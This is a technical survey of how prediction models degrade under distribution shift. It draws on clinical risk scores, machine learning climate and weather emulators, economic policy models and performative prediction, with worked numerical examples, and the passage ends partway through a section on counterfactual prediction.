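EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, overestimated deaths by a growing margin in data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model's average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, the death rate had fallen to 2.8% and the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. The formula had not changed, so the higher predictions mean that patients had more of the recorded risk factors. This shift in the inputs alone should have raised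 the death rate. The fall in the death rate therefore suggests that the risk had dropped for patients with the same recorded risk factors, probably because care improved.

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive-care patients in Silesia, Poland, from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes two kinds of calibration drift. In level drift, all risks rise or fall together, and one correction to the baseline repairs the model. In structural drift, the weights of individual risk factors change, and the model needs refitting. The study found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations between risk factors and death differed significantly between periods, as would be expected in structural drift, but these changes partly cancelled out. A model from the earlier years still ranked later patients well, and its only clear fault was that it predicted too many deaths.

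Which models drift least seems to depend on the setting. Davis found less calibration drift in random forests and neural networks than in most regressions. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* cites a study of hospital readmissions with the opposite result. In that study, logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients, while tree-based models had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93. A slope of 1 means that differences in predicted risk match differences in actual risk, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme.

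Miscalibration on later patients can have causes other than a shift. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested a model on 152 patients treated after its development. Neither the outcome rate nor any of the six inputs had changed significantly, and the AUC was 0.88, but the calibration slope was 0.58. The low slope could be due to concept shift or to a model that was already too confident when it was built. A moderate shift in the inputs is also possible, because 152 patients are too few to rule it out.

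Drift does not always matter in practice. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium. Their AUCs were stable over the years, but calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium. Even so, the models remained as useful for decisions as before when correct alarms were weighed against false ones.

### Models already in use

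Most of these clinical studies applied a model to stored records. Independent tests of models that staff use are rarer. The best known concerns a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the software company Epic supplied to hundreds of US hospitals. Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the company's figures of 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) cite this as a motivating case in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*.

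Distribution shift may account for only part of that gap. The result of such a test also depends on how researchers define sepsis and on whether they count predictions made after doctors have started treatment.

The COVID-19 pandemic then exposed the same model to a disease absent from its training data. Wong and colleagues counted its alerts at 24 US hospitals in the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 admissions. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, although the hospitals had about a third fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. The count measures the burden on staff but not the error rate, because it does not separate false alarms from alerts for the additional patients who really were seriously ill.

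A well-known case outside hospitals is a model that estimated flu incidence from internet searches. Yao and colleagues write that it did remarkably well in 2008 but predicted twice the actual incidence in 2013.

### Dividing a drop into its parts

When a model in use gets worse, the remedy depends on the cause. If the inputs have changed, reweighting the old data or collecting cases from new groups may be enough. If the outcomes for given inputs have changed, the old labels are out of date. Cai and colleagues developed a method that divides an observed drop in performance between these causes. It requires some labelled cases from the new conditions, but fewer than training a new model would.

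Because outcomes are comparable only where source and target overlap, the method constructs a shared distribution, concentrated on inputs that are common in both.

1. Measure the model's error on held-out source cases and on labelled target cases.
2. Train a domain classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that an input x came from the target, giving the two data sets equal weight.
3. Weight each source case by π(x) and each target case by 1 − π(x). The inputs in both data sets now follow the same distribution, proportional to p_source · p_target / (p_source + p_target).
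4. Compute the model's error on each of the weighted data sets.
5. Put the four errors in order (source, weighted source, weighted target, target) and take the differences between neighbours.

The first difference is the effect of moving from source inputs to shared inputs. The second is the effect of changed outcomes, since the weighted data sets have the same inputs. The third is the effect of moving from shared inputs to target inputs, including any that the source lacks.

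Suppose a hospital's patients fall into three groups, and group C appears only in the target.

| Group | Share in source | Share in target | Share in shared distribution | Error in source | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 25% | 60% | 10% | 15% |
| B | 25% | 25% | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| C | 0% | 50% | 0% | none | 45% |

The model's error is 15% on the source and 35% on the target. With the shared mix of 60% A and 40% B, it is 18% using the source's error rates for each group and 23% using the target's. Of the 20-point increase, 3 points therefore come from a harder mix of familiar patients, 5 from changed outcomes and 12 from inputs that are rare or absent in the source.

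Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts whose cause they knew. They trained models to predict from US census data whether a person has a job, and later applied the method to satellite images. The table gives each part of the drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shift | Source to shared inputs | Changed outcomes | Shared to target inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
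| People up to 25 to the whole population | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people up to 25 to the whole population | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, ordinary network | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, domain-adversarial network | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In the first case, the researchers had deliberately withheld each person's education. People in Maryland tend to be more educated than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment, so people who looked the same in the data had different chances of having a job in the two states. The method correctly attributed most of the drop in accuracy to this difference. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70% without any training data from Maryland.

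For the model trained only on people up to 25, almost all of the drop in accuracy came from inputs that the training data did not cover. Adding older people to the training data raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but too few of them, reweighting alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

The satellite image results show why domain-adversarial training often disappoints. As intended, it cut the loss from shifted features from 7.4 points to 1.7. But images with the same features now had different outcomes in the source and the target, which accounted for a loss of 5.3 points, so the total drop barely changed. This is the rise in joint error that Zhao and colleagues warned about, measured on real data.

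The division between input shift and concept shift depends on which inputs the analyst uses. The difference between the two states appears as a shift in the inputs if the data include education, and as concept shift if they don't. A large share for "changed outcomes" may therefore mean that a variable is missing, rather than that outcomes arise differently in the two states.

The method also measures changes in outcomes only where the source and target inputs overlap. In the hospital example, the 12 points attributed to inputs outside the overlap could include a change in outcomes among group C, but nobody can tell without source cases from that group. If the source and target have no inputs in common, the method does not apply.

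### Late labels and missing failures

Methods that use outcomes from the target can't be applied until those outcomes are known. A model that predicts readmission within 15 days can be checked within weeks, but checking a model of five-year cancer risk takes five years, by which time the patient population has changed again.

Some outcomes are never recorded, and the missing ones are seldom a random sample. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a hospital confirms a diagnosis only in patients it tests. Suppose 80% of cases get a label and the model is wrong about 5% of them, but it is wrong about 30% of the rest. The error rate on labeled cases is 5%, but the true error rate is 10%. Using a model can also change the outcomes that are later recorded, as *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* points out about a model for chest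 pain.

The published cases are not a random sample of models. Benchmarks such as Wild-Time use data selected to show a fall in performance, which exaggerates how common decay is. A company that sells a model has little reason to publish its failures, and outside tests depend on hospitals that have the data and staff to run them and are willing to report the results. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

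If a hospital refits its model every January, its data include errors only from models less than a year old and do not show how a five-year-old model would perform. Models left unchanged for a decade, like those in the Veterans Affairs study, provide evidence over a longer period but overstate the errors at a hospital that recalibrates every year. Comparing models by how long they stayed in use is also misleading, because hospitals are more likely to replace the ones that drift.

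A change in treatment or coding affects every later year, so the years in a record are not independent tests, and ten years of data may contain only two or three separate shifts. The record also contains only past shifts. A hospital that ran temporal splits on all its admissions from 2000 to 2019 would not have tested its model on patients with COVID-19.

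## Simulated futures: machine learning models of a changing climate

Climate scientists can simulate a distribution shift before it appears in any record, whereas hospitals and lenders have no comparable simulator. A climate simulator divides the atmosphere and ocean into cells and uses the laws of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each cell changes over time. When run with higher greenhouse gas levels, it produces both the inputs and the outcomes of a warmer world. Researchers can therefore train a machine learning model on a simulated present and measure its error on a simulated future.

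Climate also comes unusually close to pure covariate shift. Warm, moist air forms clouds by the same laws in 2090 as in 1990, and only the frequency of such air changes. But the shift is purely covariate only if the model's inputs include everything that affects the outcome. Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* that p(y|x) changes too. Their models predict temperature and precipitation from the levels of greenhouse gases and other pollutants. The ocean takes decades to warm, so the same level of carbon dioxide can go with different temperatures, depending on how quickly it was reached. A model that lacks this history faces concept shift, although no physical law has changed.

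### The shift since 1979

Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, first checked whether the climate has already shifted measurably. They used ERA5, a reanalysis that reconstructs past global weather by combining observations with a weather model. For each month from 1979 to 2025, they calculated the global averages of surface temperature, precipitation, water vapour and the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals. They then compared 1979–1988 with four later periods using energy distance, a measure of how much two samples differ, and calculated p-values by shuffling months between the periods.

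The p-values fell as the periods got later, and two other distance measures showed the same trend. A lower p-value is stronger evidence that a shift exists, but it does not by itself show that the shift is larger. The samples were of similar size (120 months in the first decade and 84 to 120 in each later period), so a growing shift is the natural explanation. But with 1,000 shuffles the p-value cannot go below about 0.001, however much the climate changes. Shuffling also treats months as independent, although a warm month during an El Niño is usually followed by another, so the test probably overstates the evidence for a shift.

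Global averaging removes most of the variation due to weather, which makes a trend easier to detect. The inputs to a model that works on one location at a time vary far more, so the same warming is a smaller shift relative to that variation.

### Seasons as a stand-in for future shift

Simulating many possible futures takes a lot of computation, so Stanley-Clamp and colleagues looked for the same kind of shift in existing data. Between winter and summer, temperature, humidity and snow cover all change while the physics stays the same. Climate scientists already use the seasons this way. For example, they measure how much sunlight the ground absorbs as snow melts each spring to help estimate how strongly future snow loss will add to warming.

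Their experiment tested whether a model that copes well with a change of season also copes well with four decades of climate change.

1. Choose 200 neural network designs at random, varying their size and training settings.
2. Train each design on one season from all years and measure its error on the opposite season.
3. Train each design again on all months of 1979–1988 and measure its error on 2019–2025.
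4. Check whether the designs with lower error in step 2 also have lower error in step 3.

The networks predicted the logarithm of monthly precipitation at each grid point from the other three variables. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues excluded designs that fit their training data badly, and ran the experiment separately in the tropics and mid-latitudes of each hemisphere. In three of the four regions, error across seasons significantly predicted error across the 40 years.

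They attribute the exception to a weak climate signal. When four decades of change affect the networks almost equally, their ranking is mostly noise. They suggest checking for this in advance by comparing each network's test error with its training error under both shifts. But that check uses labelled data from 2019–2025, which a forecaster in 1988 would not have had.

The correlation could also arise because some designs are better at predicting precipitation in any season or decade. Ruling this out would require showing that seasonal error predicts later error better than in-sample error does. The result supports using seasonal error to choose between models, at least for this one task, but not to forecast how accurate the chosen model will be, because a correlation ranks designs without giving the size of their future errors.

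### Relative error

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues then applied the seasonal test to emulators, which are fast machine learning substitutes for slow parts of a climate simulator. Most global simulators use cells too large to represent individual clouds. An emulator takes the conditions in a column of air and predicts how clouds, convection and radiation will change those conditions.

Raw errors are misleading here because some seasons are harder to predict than others. The relative error corrects for this by dividing a model's error on a season by the error of a model of the same design trained on that season. Suppose a model trained on winter gives these results.

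| Test season | Error of winter-trained model | Error of model trained on the test season | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Spring | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.50 |
| Summer | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.05 |

The model's raw error doubles in summer, but it is only 5% higher than the error of a model trained on summer data, so the shift explains little of the increase. In spring the raw error rises by just 20%, but it is 50% higher than the error of a model trained on spring data. The yearbook experiments also separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the data, by dividing an old model's accuracy by that of a newly trained one.

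Relative error measures robustness, not accuracy. An emulator that always predicts "no change" is useless, but its relative error is exactly 1 because it makes the same error whatever season it was trained on.

The data came from ClimSim, a benchmark built from a ten-year climate simulation. The experiment produced 336 emulators, one for each combination of seven network designs, four regions, four training seasons and three random starting points. Each was tested on the three seasons not used to train it. Relative error rose with energy distance, and the table shows the range of correlations between that distance and the logarithm of the relative error.

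| Results grouped by | Weakest correlation | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Region | 0.45 (northern tropics) | 0.57 (northern mid-latitudes) |
| Predicted process | 0.32 (temperature and moisture) | 0.54 (precipitation and wind) |
| Training season | 0.21 (September–November) | 0.48 (December–February) |
| Network design | 0.34 (a U-Net) | 0.54 (a recurrent network) |

All of these correlations are statistically significant, but even in the strongest, distance explains only about a third of the variation in relative error. The 336 emulators also provide less evidence than they appear to, because four regions with six pairs of seasons each give only 24 distinct distances, and the significance tests treat hundreds of results at those distances as independent.

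Some exceptions have a clear physical cause. Radiation emulators trained on December–February did better on March–May than on September–November, although March–May was further from the training data in energy distance. The error came mainly from heat radiated down to the surface, which depends on temperature and humidity, and early spring still resembles winter in those two variables. Differences in the other inputs had increased the distance. For cloud changes, emulators trained on September–November did better on June–August than those trained on June–August itself, because the autumn data covered the summer range and extended beyond it.

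Stanley-Clamp and colleagues conclude that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to generalise beyond its training distribution. The experiment shows this only for emulators trained on a single season, but in practice emulators are trained on whole years. The simulation also has a stationary climate, so none of the 336 emulators was tested on a warmer one.

### Testing on simulated decades to come

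Agana Navarro and colleagues trained three networks on 1850–2014 and tested them on 2015–2100 under a low-emissions and a high-emissions scenario, using output from two simulators. The table shows the change in error between held-out data from the training period and the high-emissions scenario.

| Network | Temperature, EC-Earth3 | Temperature, MPI-ESM | Precipitation, EC-Earth3 | Precipitation, MPI-ESM |
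|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | −3.9% | −2.7% | +7.2% | +4.7% |
| ConvLSTM | −4.6% | −3.4% | +6.7% | +3.5% |
| ClimaX | +8.2% | +6.3% | +8.4% | +6.9% |

Precipitation errors rose in every case, but less under low emissions. Temperature errors fell for the two simpler networks but rose for ClimaX, a larger pretrained model that was still the most accurate of the three.

An increase in error of at most 8.4% over most of a century is weak evidence of robustness here, because these networks had learned little to begin with. Even on held-out historical data, their errors were between 0.8 and 1.1, while good emulators reach 0.2 to 0.3. Agana Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that all three networks were underfitted. The percentages also compare raw errors, so the fall in error for temperature may only mean that a steady warming trend is easy to predict. Without a network trained on the future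 period for comparison, the results don't separate the effect of distribution shift from the difficulty of predicting that period.

### Ten-day forecasts in a warmer world

Results from machine learning weather models seem to contradict this. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) tested three such models, AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, whose training data began in 1979 and ended no later than 2021. They started a ten-day forecast from every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. The simulated year was 2.9 K warmer than pre-industrial times, but only about 1.5 K warmer than 2023.

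Errors in surface temperature were about as large in 2049 as in 2023, but two of the models drifted back towards the climate they had trained on. AIFS cooled by 0.04 K per day and Pangu-Weather by 0.07 K per day, though Pangu-Weather also cooled by about 0.03 K per day in 2023. GraphCast's global average barely drifted, but only because cooling over land cancelled warming over tropical oceans. In the colder conditions of 1955, AIFS and GraphCast warmed by about 0.3 K in ten days.

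A drift that is negligible in a forecast can ruin a projection. If a model's typical error after ten days is 2.5 K, a drift of 0.04 K per day adds a bias of 0.4 K, which raises the root-mean-square error only to 2.53 K. The simulator also supplies an already warm starting state for each forecast, so the model only has to predict the next few days of change.

A climate projection feeds the model's output back in as its next input thousands of times, and nothing resets it to the correct climate. At a drift of 0.04 K per day, the 1.5 K of warming since 2023 would disappear in about 38 days. The drift would probably slow as the model approached the conditions in its training data, but by then it would be simulating the wrong climate. An error of 0.4 K also hardly matters when forecasting whether Tuesday will be hot, but it is more than a quarter of the warming when estimating a change of 1.5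 K.

Some of the drift comes from missing inputs. The models do not represent sea ice, so they strongly cooled the air over the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, towards the temperatures they had learned over ice, even though much of that ice is gone in the simulation of 2049.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Average errors can hide failures on the most extreme days. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 in which a place on land broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counted by grid cell and time.

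GraphCast and FuXi were more accurate overall for temperature than HRES, the physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), but HRES was better on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The machine learning models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues infer an "implicit cap" on the models' predictions near the most extreme training observations.

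Later papers dispute this inference, because even an ideal forecast would show part of the pattern. These models output a single number, which training pushes towards the average of plausible outcomes. Suppose the best possible forecast for an afternoon is a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. The model correctly predicts 38°C. Afternoons that break the record average 41.1°C, so the forecast for them is too low by 3.1°C on average. For afternoons that exceed 42°C, it is too low by 4.7°C on average. The shortfall grows with the margin above the record, even though the forecast is perfect, because the analyst picked the cases by their outcome.

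Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and added tests that also count false alarms, in which HRES still did better. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. For temperature, the ranking depended on which reconstruction of the weather they compared the forecasts with. All three machine learning models had smaller errors on records than HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when measured against ECMWF's own analysis. HRES was better at predicting the strength of record winds with either reconstruction.

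*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the models contain similar amounts of information about extremes and that the rankings differ mostly because each score penalises a different kind of miscalibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compares how well the models could perform after recalibration and finds that machine learning models do better in most cases.

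An ensemble avoids the averaging problem by producing many possible forecasts instead of one. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two machine learning ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. The machine learning ensembles' Brier scores for record heat three days ahead were 24% and 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for the machine learning ensembles.

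The machine learning ensembles' advantage also depended on the reference data. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Results were mixed against ERA5, but the ensembles again did better, by 7% to 19%, when evaluated against 5,778 weather stations.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested forecasts further beyond the records. For forecasts two days ahead, four machine learning ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old heat record, and 55–62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. However, only 28 cases were that extreme, and most of the gain came from giving less probability to extremes that did not happen. On those 28 cases, the ensemble WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics-based one.

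The claim that machine learning models cannot forecast beyond their local records is too strong for heat, but doubts remain for wind. Forecasting record local heat does not settle whether the models can extrapolate, because a temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in Seville and appears many times in global training data. Removing a type of event from the training data altogether would give better evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite one such case, in which FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones much better if its training data included them.

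### Inputs that stay in range

One remedy is to use inputs whose values change less as the atmosphere warms. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so in a climate 4 K warmer the same relative humidity means about 31% more vapour. A model that uses the amount of vapour will receive values outside its training data, while relative humidity still mostly lies between 0 and 100%. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler et al., 2024) proposed replacing the amount of vapour with relative humidity, and temperature with a measure of how buoyant a rising plume of air would be.

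Finding such variables takes expertise and much trial and error. Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, had a network learn them instead. It compresses the temperature and moisture at each height into three numbers, and a second network must reconstruct the original inputs from them. Training pushes two of the three numbers to have the same distribution in the present and the warmer climate. A third network then learns to predict the effects of clouds and convection from those two, using outcomes from the present climate only.

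They tested the methods on a simulated planet covered entirely by ocean, under a control climate and one with a sea surface 4 K warmer. The table gives the average R² (1 is a perfect prediction).

| Inputs | R² in control climate | R² in climate 4 K warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Original temperature and moisture | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Learned by CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

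Models using the original and hand-made inputs both scored 0.72 in the control climate, so in-sample performance did not reveal that the original inputs would fail under warming. With the hand-made inputs, the score fell a little over half as much. CERA scored highest in both climates, though its results varied more between training runs than those from the hand-made inputs. Part of the remaining loss may occur because the warmer climate is harder to predict, but testing this would require a model trained on data from that climate.

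CERA matches features between source and target, as domain-adversarial networks do, an approach that can raise the joint error. Matching probably helps here because the physical relation is the same in both climates, and because the reconstruction step stops the network from matching features by discarding information. The method also needs inputs from the warmer climate. For the real future, these have to come from a simulator, but the simulator does not have to predict the outcomes correctly.

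### Separate sub-models for clear and cloudy skies

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tried dividing the task instead. A warmer climate may have a new mix of clear and cloudy skies, but each kind of sky should still transmit radiation in much the same way. They trained four small networks to predict radiation at the surface, one for each combination of sky (clear or cloudy) and radiation (sunlight or heat). Of 12 variables, each network received only the 4 to 10 expected to be relevant on physical grounds. A formula estimated cloud cover and used it to blend the clear-sky and cloudy-sky predictions.

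The four-part model was compared with a single large network and with a set of physical equations that had only 38 adjustable parameters. Across seasons, the equations had the lowest relative error but the least accurate in-sample predictions. The four-part model fell between the equations and the ordinary networks on both measures. It was more robust than the networks and more accurate in-sample than the equations.

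Stanley-Clamp and colleagues note that the single large network lost more of its accuracy under shift but was still more accurate than the more robust models in every season they tested. The sub-models would be preferable only if the shift were larger than a change of season and the trend continued that far. The experiment covers only radiation, and someone has to know the right division in advance.

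### When the simulator is wrong

A model's error on a simulated future measures its disagreement with the simulator. If the simulator forms too few clouds in a warmer world, an emulator that copies it perfectly will also predict too few clouds, but its measured error will be zero. Comparing several simulators reveals some of these flaws, but not those that all of them share.

A simulated test can also overstate a model's accuracy. In the first two days of its forecasts, AIFS had lower errors in the simulated 2049 than in the real 2023. Rackow and colleagues suggest that this is because the simulation used ECMWF's weather model, which was also used to produce part of AIFS's training data. Similarly, ClimaX had been trained on historical runs of many climate simulators before Agana Navarro and colleagues trained it further for their test.

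Simplified experiments leave out much of what will change. The ocean planet has no land, ice sheets or cities, and its sea surface warms by the same 4 K everywhere, whereas real warming is uneven. Real data avoid these simplifications but cover only the warming so far, so the test from 1979–1988 to 2019–2025 cannot show how well a model will perform in a climate warmer than today's.

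## When an intervention changes the outcome

A hospital that acts on a predicted risk changes which patients are treated, and therefore which patients die, whereas a climate emulator's forecast does not change the climate.

Suppose a hospital has always given intensive care to patients with a certain condition, and 5% of them died. A calibrated model trained on its records predicts a 5% risk of death for these patients. The hospital then starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 7%. Without intensive care, 25% of patients with the condition die. The same kinds of patients still arrive, so PAD is 0, but the true risk is now five times the predicted risk.

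The model estimated p(death | condition), the probability of death among patients observed with the condition, which was 5%. The rule should have been based on the probability of death if the hospital sent these patients home instead, often written p(death | condition, do(send home)), which was 25%. Tests on random splits, temporal splits and records from other hospitals with the same practice would all have confirmed the 5%. After the rule takes effect, the difference shows up as concept shift caused by the rule itself. *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) describes a prediction for any other treatment as "pure extrapolation" when patients of a certain kind always get the same treatment.

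### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method, which generates readable rules, produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

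Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the developers chose logistic regression. Both kinds of model had learned that asthma lowers risk. In the logistic regression model, the developers could see the weight on asthma and change it. They could have repaired the networks too, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not tell which other patterns of this kind the networks had learned.

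Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible model that is still readable because it sums one curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. On 14,199 pneumonia patients, it had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

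The proposed repair is to delete such terms or redraw them by hand. Deleting the asthma term gives asthmatics roughly the same predicted risk as similar patients without asthma, which is still too low if asthmatics would do worse at home. Redrawing it requires an estimate of how many would die at home, which the records contain little information about. A readable model helps an expert notice the problem if the pattern looks wrong, but correcting it requires other evidence.

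### Economic policy

People may change their behaviour as soon as they learn of a new economic policy. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that the large statistical models of the time could not predict the effects of new policies, however well they forecast the next few quarters. The equations in these models describe decisions by households and firms, which depend on what people expect. A new policy changes those expectations, so it changes the equations too. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

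One of the examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for employment and output to be higher when inflation is higher. In Lucas's version, each supplier sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, suppliers mistake part of the rise for higher demand for their own products and produce more. Output therefore depends on unexpected inflation:

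output = trend + s · (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose s is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2%. In years when inflation is 4%, output is 1% above trend, and this relation is stable in the data. A government that relies on it might raise inflation to 4% permanently and expect output to stay 1% above trend. Once people expect 4% inflation, the gain disappears. The source data included years with 4% inflation, so the model's failure is not due to inputs outside the source range.

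Tax credits for firms that buy equipment are another example. The standard method treated every change in the credit as permanent, but firms that expect a credit to end soon have a reason to buy while it lasts. Lucas considered a credit that is available for an average of one year and then absent for an average of five. He calculated that switching it on raises the capital firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicts. More realistic delays in investment would probably lower that figure somewhat.

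These calculations from simple models, not a record of failed forecasts, show that the error can be large. Its size in a real case depends on how quickly people learn about a policy and respond. Lucas accepted that the existing models were good at short-term forecasting. Forecasters kept correcting their equations for recent errors, much as a hospital might recalibrate a model every year. These corrections work for gradual change but provide no information about an untried policy. Lucas thought that economists could still predict the effects of clear, announced rules if they modelled how people's decisions depend on the rule.

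### Models that change their own data

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such feedback. They write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ, so every model has its own target distribution. A model θ* is performatively stable, or a stable point, if no other model has a lower average loss on the distribution that θ* produces:

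θ* = the θ that minimizes the average of loss(θ) over D(θ*).

Retraining a stable model on the data it produces returns the same model.

The coin-flip example in "Performative Prediction" can be adapted to lending. Half of a bank's borrowers look risky and half look safe. Before the bank uses any model, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group default. Once it uses one, the true default rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the prediction is above 50%, and falls by the same amount for every 10 points below. The first model predicts 70% for the risky group, but 74% default. The retrained model predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both converge to 75%.

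Other predictions can be more accurate than the stable model's. If the bank predicted default rates of 83.3% for the risky group and 16.7% for the safe group, the actual rates would be 76.7% and 23.3%. These predictions are miscalibrated, but their average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point. The error is lower because the predictions make borrowers' outcomes easier to predict, partly by causing more of the risky borrowers to default. Low error on the resulting data therefore does not show that the bank's use of the model did any good.

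Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and the distribution responds weakly enough to changes in the model. The intensive-care example violates the last condition. Any prediction below 7% sends the patients home, where 25% die, and any higher prediction keeps them in care, where 5% die. No prediction is stable, so a hospital that retrained on each year's data alone would alternate between predicting 5% and 25% forever.

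Under similar conditions, stable models are also close to the most accurate one if the distribution responds only weakly to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) reports that stable models can be very inaccurate without such conditions, and concludes that a modeller has to anticipate the model's effects instead of just retraining.

### Accurate models that harm patients

Feedback can also hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and stops treating patients whose predicted survival is low. These patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones.

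The numbers in the table are invented, and the groups are the same size. The model learned its predictions of 60% and 40% from patients who all received treatment.

| Policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, all | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Treat only if predicted survival is above 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

The model's AUC improves because using it leads to the deaths of patients it had already ranked as likely to die. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even though the treatment effects were not extreme.

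Calibration does reveal a change here, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients of whom 20% survive. But if the hospital retrains the model, the new one predicts 20% and the same patients go untreated. The new model is calibrated and performatively stable, but the policy is as harmful as before. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical case with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital never offers ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, and the technology improves enough to save some of them, the hospital's records will not show the improvement.

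The opposite error is to withdraw a model that helps. Suppose a model separates a clinic's patients into two equal groups, one with a 30% risk of a heart attack and the other with a 10% risk, and the clinic treats the first group so effectively that its risk also falls to 10%. The treatment's success lowers the model's AUC from 0.66 to 0.50.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed no treatment that affects the outcome, and they call such a model useless for decisions. That conclusion is too strong if the decision has other benefits. If radiotherapy did nothing for patients with fast-growing tumours, withholding it would leave survival and calibration unchanged and spare those patients the side effects. The proofs also assume a single yes-or-no input and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one, so they show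 what can happen but not how often it does.

### What can justify a counterfactual prediction

The most direct evidence comes from randomised data. If researchers assign treatments at random, any other differences between treated and untreated patients are due to chance, so the outcomes observed under each treatment estimate what would happen if doctors chose it. To test a whole policy, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to a random selection of caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. But randomising care is often unethical, as it would have been for asthmatics with pneumonia.

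Ordinary records can sometimes substitute for a trial. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to severe cases.

| Severity | Treated patients | Deaths if treated | Untreated patients | Deaths if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 2% | 400 | 4% |
| Severe | 400 | 20% | 100 | 40% |
| **All** | **500** | **16.4%** | **500** | **11.2%** |
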